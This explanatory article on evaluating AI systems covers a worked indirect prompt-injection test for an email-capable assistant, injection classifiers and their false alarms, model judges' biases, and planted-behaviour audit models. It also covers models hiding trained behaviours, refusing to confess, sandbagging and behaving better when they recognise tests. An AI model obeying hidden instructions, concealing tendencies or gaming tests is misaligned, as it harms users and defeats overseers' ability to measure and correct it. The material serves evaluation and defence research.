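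Some evaluations test methods for auditing models. Each subject is a whole model, and the verdict is a finding about that model, such as "this model always flatters the user".

### From a Ghera test case to a hidden instruction

In Ghera's broadcast-receiver test case, a malicious app sends a message that makes a vulnerable app act on an email request, and a line in the phone's log proves it. A similar test can check whether a model follows instructions hidden in a document, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Suppose an office assistant built on a language model can read files and send email. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

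1. Write a ten-page report, and make a second copy with one extra sentence on page six that tells the reader to email the file to a certain address.
2. Set up a mail server that the assistant can send to but cannot alter.
3. Ask the assistant to summarise the report, 20 times with each copy, starting afresh each time.
4. Count the messages to that address in the server's log.
5. Check that each summary includes a fact from page ten, since an assistant that stopped reading on page five would pass without facing the attack.

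| Ghera | Hidden-instruction test |
|---|---|
| Malicious app | Report with the extra sentence |
| Vulnerable app | Assistant, if it obeys the sentence |
| Line in the phone's log | Entry in the mail server's log |
| Secure app under the same attack | Same assistant with the clean report |
| Stated Android versions | Stated model version, prompt and tools |

Ghera's control runs the same attack on a repaired target. Nobody has a repaired copy of the model, so the control in this test gives the same assistant a clean report, without the hidden sentence. If the assistant still emails the report to the address, something other than the hidden sentence is responsible.

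The result is also less certain than Ghera's. An assistant that obeys the sentence 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of sending no emails in 20 runs, so this result doesn't rule out a serious problem. The assistant might also obey a different sentence. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result and the frequency of security-critical failures as well as the average, because an agent that is safe in one run may not be safe in the next.

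### How AI benchmarks measure up

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices, giving each practice between 0 and 15 points. Fourteen of the benchmarks had neither repeated runs nor any measure of statistical uncertainty. Seventeen had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the published results, four had scripts for only some of the results, and three had scripts for all of them.

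Cao, Chan and colleagues surveyed 672 benchmarks for programming tasks from 2014 to 2025, using their own 55-point checklist, HOW2BENCH.

| What was missing | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A description of the hardware and software used | 94% |
| Public logs of the experiments | At least 80% |
| Any protection against contamination | 80% |
| Removal of duplicates | 67% |
| Repeated runs | 67% |
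| Any check on the quality of the data | 46% |
| The prompts | 38% |
| A complete public release | 17% |

Many of these benchmarks use tests to grade programs that a model writes, but more than 80% of their makers did not consider how much of the program the tests run, and an incorrect program can pass weak tests.

These figures describe what papers report, so if a benchmark's makers checked its answers but didn't mention it, Cao, Chan and colleagues counted the answers as unchecked. The number of new benchmarks with some human checking rose from 84 in 2024 to 193 in 2025, but the number of flawed benchmarks also rose because so many new ones appeared. Researchers' attitudes are part of the problem, since over 40% of the 49 who answered a questionnaire considered it unimportant to record the hardware and software behind an experiment.

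Benchmarks for agents depend most on supporting software, but they disclose less than older kinds of benchmark. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) gives twelve agent benchmarks an average of 0.38 out of 1 for disclosure, compared with 0.66 for the older kinds. None of the twelve fully specified its supporting software, mainly because they identified the test environment by a label that its maintainers can move to a different version, instead of a hash, which would have fixed the exact contents.

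A well-documented benchmark can still have wrong answers. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 to read the instructions, test environment and grading rules for 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent looked for faults such as a prompt that asks for sorted records without stating the order, when the test accepts only one. It reported a major fault, one serious enough to make the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks.

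| Field | Tasks with a major fault |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 13.2% |
| Coding | 14.1% |
| Agents and tool use | 20.6% |
| Science | 25.7% |
| Medicine | 41.5% |
| Safety and alignment | 42.2% |

Human reviewers checked 56 of the major faults, fully confirming 73% and at least partly confirming 91%. If those rates held everywhere, between 19% and 23% of the tasks would have a real fault of the reported kind. But the reviewed faults came from 12 prominent benchmarks, so the figure for safety is less certain. The agent also missed 7 of 21 problems that a benchmark's maintainers had fixed independently.

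Safety benchmarks had the worst results, even though Wang, Bianchi and colleagues had excluded benchmarks with inherently subjective grading. About half of the faults in safety benchmarks concerned the grading, which often relies on another model.

### Letting another model do the grading

An automated test can show whether a program sorts a list, but not whether an answer is helpful or a refusal is justified. For such questions, evaluators often give a second model the task, the answer and a set of criteria, and ask it to grade the answer. People can check the model's grades by grading a sample of the answers themselves, without seeing the grades the model gave. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which strong model judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time on open-ended conversation.

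Raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is rare. Suppose a person and a model judge each call 100 of 1,000 replies harmful, and they agree on 900 of the 1,000. That is 90% agreement, but they agree on only 50 of the harmful replies, so the judge missed half of those that the person found. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so Cohen's kappa is

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

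Model judges also have biases unrelated to answer quality. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) describes earlier findings that judges tend to favour longer answers and that swapping the order of two answers can change which one wins. An evaluator can measure the order effect by running every comparison in both orders.

A judge's bias toward its own family of models is harder to measure, because the family's answers may really be better. A simple approach is to use other judges for comparison:

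own-family bias = how often the judge picks its family's answers − how often the other judges pick them

*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an own-family bias of +3.80% for a Gemma judge, +2.63% for a Llama judge and −2.78% for a Qwen judge. The Qwen judge was harsher on its own family than the other judges were. But this method can't show whether a given judge or the other judges are mistaken.

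*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) adds human scores. Three models answered the same questions. For each answer, the researchers calculated how far a judge's score lay from that judge's average for the three answers, and subtracted the same figure for the human raters. They then subtracted the average result for judges from other families. The remainder was at most 0.035 standard deviations for any family, which chance easily explains.

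*Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites other work that did find own-family bias after adjusting for quality. The bias evidently varies with the judges and the task, so evaluators need to measure it in each new suite. If they can't, they can at least avoid judges from the same family as a model under test.

The judge's instructions may matter more than its model family. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a Llama model judged whether texts contained hidden instructions. It detected between 11% and 93% of the attacks, depending on which of four wordings was used for its own instructions. With the wording that led it to detect 93%, it also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one collection. Anyone who publishes a score from a model judge should therefore publish the judge's exact prompt and its false-alarm rate.

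### Classifiers of malicious prompts

Many companies use a small classifier to screen text before it reaches the main model. False alarms block legitimate requests, and they may affect security staff most because their ordinary questions resemble attacks.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, measured this with 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as explanations of how prompt injection works. They selected 872 from public collections by topic and wrote the other 600 themselves. A second person relabelled 200 of the prompts without seeing the first person's labels or any classifier's output, and the two agreed on whether the prompt was harmless in 199 cases. Shire and Kim also published a hash of every file.

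| Classifier | Trained on the suite's training data | F1 on the ordinary test | False alarms on look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-FT | Yes | 98.8% | 38% |
| DistilBERT | Yes | 98.3% | 47% |
| Word and word-pair frequencies | Yes | 96.6% | 41% |
| ProtectAI | No | 90.4% | 22% |
| DeBERTa-PI | No | 80.4% | 80% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | No | 56.9% | 18% |
| PromptGuard 2 | No | 53.9% | 15% |

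DeBERTa-v3-FT raised false alarms on only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, so the usual test doesn't reveal the problem. Raising the alarm threshold didn't solve it. For the three classifiers trained on the suite's data, no threshold kept F1 at 95% or more with false alarms on at most 10% of the public look-alikes. PromptGuard 2 had the fewest false alarms but missed 63% of the attacks.

The look-alikes are deliberately difficult, so these rates don't predict how often a classifier would block ordinary users. The table also isn't a fair ranking, because the first three classifiers had the advantage of training on similar data. Shire and Kim compare classifiers only within groups.

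They also tried adding harmless look-alikes to the training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts they had written themselves, but left many on the prompts from public collections. A suite containing only their own prompts would have made the problem look solved.

Classifiers that protect agents have to read calendar entries, database records and other tool output, which look different from a user's prompt. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 classifiers on such text. AgentDojo and τ-bench, two benchmarks for agents, include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a model, so every output was certain to be harmless. He then planted attacks in the data and ran the same calls again, so any output that differed from the clean one contained an attack. Searching for the attack's text would have failed because AgentDojo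 changes the line breaks.

The table gives the share of attacks each classifier detected when Liu set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless text. The last column uses each classifier's default threshold instead. BIPIA is an older benchmark with attacks in emails, tables and code.

| Classifier | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA | False alarms on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82% | 100% | 38% | 0% |
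| Prismor | 72% | 15% | 4% | 6.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69% | 58% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Sheltron | 20% | 95% | 57% | 10.6% |
| PIGuard | 2% | 53% | 95% | 29.5% |

A buyer who relied on BIPIA would choose PIGuard, which is nearly useless on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged a message that said only "Password updated." If an agent had to stop at every alarm, PIGuard's false alarms would block 60% of AgentDojo's tasks. Across all 15 classifiers, the detection rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were unrelated. The false-alarm rankings on the two agent benchmarks were fairly similar.

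PIGuard's training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA. Liu used only BIPIA attacks that were absent from that data, so memorised attacks can't explain the score, but the surrounding emails and tables were of a kind PIGuard had seen in training. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. It detected 52% of the outputs containing those 53 attacks and 56% of the outputs containing the other nine. Detection evidently depended on whether the whole input resembled the training data.

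The detection rates would probably be lower in real use. Liu chose each threshold on the same data he used for scoring, and none of the attacks adapted to the classifier. The harmless outputs also came from simulated services, which are tidier than real ones.

### Models with a planted behaviour

Auditors look for a model's hidden tendencies, such as favouring one country in policy discussions. They can't easily test their methods on ordinary models, because nobody knows for certain what tendencies those models have. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives this lack of ground truth as a reason for using "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. As with injected bugs, the answer is known and researchers can vary one thing at a time.

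Marks and colleagues tried this in 2025 with a model trained to exploit errors in how its answers were scored and to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Such an exercise is hard to repeat because the participants then know the objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the teams with an agent and the single model with 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained each copy to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or inventing citations, using either conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or documents that described it. They then trained every copy not to confess, using one of two methods, so there are four versions of each behaviour.

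An agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. Another model decided whether any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools that examine the model's internal workings generally helped less.

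The training method affected the results as much as the tools did. The tools averaged 51.3% success on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which were trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A suite with only the easiest group would have made several tools look far more useful than they are.

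Allowing ten guesses makes the scoring generous. A run with nine wrong guesses and one right one counts as a success, so the score doesn't measure false alarms. The scoring can also be too strict. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the original Llama model has quirks of its own, which the agent may correctly report without getting credit.

### Whether planted behaviour is too easy to find

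NIST's injected bugs were easier to find than real ones, and behaviour planted in AI models may also be easier to find than behaviour that arises naturally. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes 33 models, each trained intensively on one narrow subject. The training changed the models' internal activity so clearly that an agent could identify the subject even while the models processed unrelated text. A tendency from ordinary, varied training would probably leave weaker and more scattered traces.

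In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training method affects how easily tools can find a planted behaviour when the behaviour is equally strong. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion, in 61 small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Tools for examining the models' internal workings still gave very different results depending on the training method. The behaviour was often harder to find when the researchers had mixed it into the model's original training, which is closer to how an accidental tendency would arise.

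One reply is that better training can make these models more realistic. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that researchers should check three things: that the model shows the planted behaviour, that it has kept its general abilities, and that its other output still resembles the original model's. To bring a damaged model closer to the original, they average the two models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training):

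new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × retrained weights

A smaller q gives a more natural model but a weaker planted behaviour.

Wang, Bau and Wallace also found that damage can make a planted behaviour harder to find. They examined 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues with a method that translates a model's internal activity into words. The method's success had a correlation of 0.76 with how much general knowledge the models had kept. Artificial training therefore doesn't always make an auditor's work easier, and no simple correction will turn a score on planted behaviour into an estimate for natural behaviour.

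The advice on training also conflicts. The 2025 study recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible to hide the traces, while Wang, Bau and Wallace warn against adding ordinary conversations arbitrarily, because this made some models' answers worse.

The reply answers only part of the objection. NIST could measure how unrealistic its injected bugs were because it also had 49 existing bugs in the same program. None of these studies has a comparable set of confirmed hidden behaviours that arose naturally. Until such a set exists, finding planted behaviour shows that a method can work, but not how often it would find a natural tendency. The fairest comparison of methods uses models trained in several ways and reports the results for each.

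### Findings with no working exploit

As evidence, the email in the mail server's log is close to a working exploit, because it shows that the assistant obeyed the hidden sentence and nobody has to interpret the assistant's words. Checking the record also works for other actions that leave one, such as deleting a file or transferring money.

Many properties of AI systems leave no such record. One of AuditBench's planted behaviours is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. A single answer that favours Russia proves little, because a model without the preference might give it too. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that the planting had worked by running each model through 50 scenarios, having another model rate the behaviour from 0 to 10, and comparing the results with the untrained Llama model. This method establishes a difference in frequency, but the result depends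 on what the judging model counts as the behaviour.

Rigour also requires checking that a model produced a result for the right reason, which is just as difficult. If a model praises a poor essay, it may be flattering the writer or it may have misjudged the essay. An evaluator can test this by submitting the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. If the model praises only the first, flattery is the better explanation. This method works only when the evaluator already suspects a particular cause and can vary it without changing anything else.

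Proving that a behaviour is absent is harder still. A sound static analyser can rule out some weaknesses in small programs for every possible run. Reuel and colleagues mention a proposal to use formal proofs for AI systems too, but nobody had tried it in practice when they wrote in 2024. Another AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. An auditor who never claimed to work there could hold thousands of conversations without seeing anything wrong.

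### When a model recognises the test

A language model may pick up clues that it is being tested and behave differently because of them, whereas an app in Ghera has the same flaw whether or not anyone is evaluating it. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe agents taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. After processing about 30 million tokens (pieces of text), the agents began to recognise that they were in a test and searched the web for the benchmark's specification. This shows that agents sometimes recognise a test and that doing so can change their behaviour. It is weaker evidence about safety tests, where the concern is that a model would behave better than usual.

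That kind of change could reverse a comparison. If a model misbehaves in a share m of ordinary situations, but recognises a share s of the tests and behaves well in those, then

measured misbehaviour = (1 − s) × m

| | Misbehaviour in use | Tests recognised | Measured misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Model B | 20% | 80% | 4% |

Model B looks safer but is twice as dangerous. An evaluation can make this error even if it is reproducible, uses identical tasks for both models and grades every answer correctly. Repeating the test won't reveal the error, because every repetition gives about the same result.

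Researchers can test whether auditors would notice a behaviour by training a model to show it. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game that used models trained to underperform on tests of ability. The auditors could not identify these models from their inputs and outputs alone.

Evaluators can make an assistant less likely to recognise a test by building it from real work. A company could take the assistant's past tasks, add a hidden instruction to some of the documents and run the tasks again with the same tools. It could also grade a random sample of the assistant's ordinary work by the same rules. If unsafe actions are more common in the ordinary work than in the tests, the test scores overstate the assistant's safety, whether because it recognised the tests or because the choice of tasks was unrealistic.
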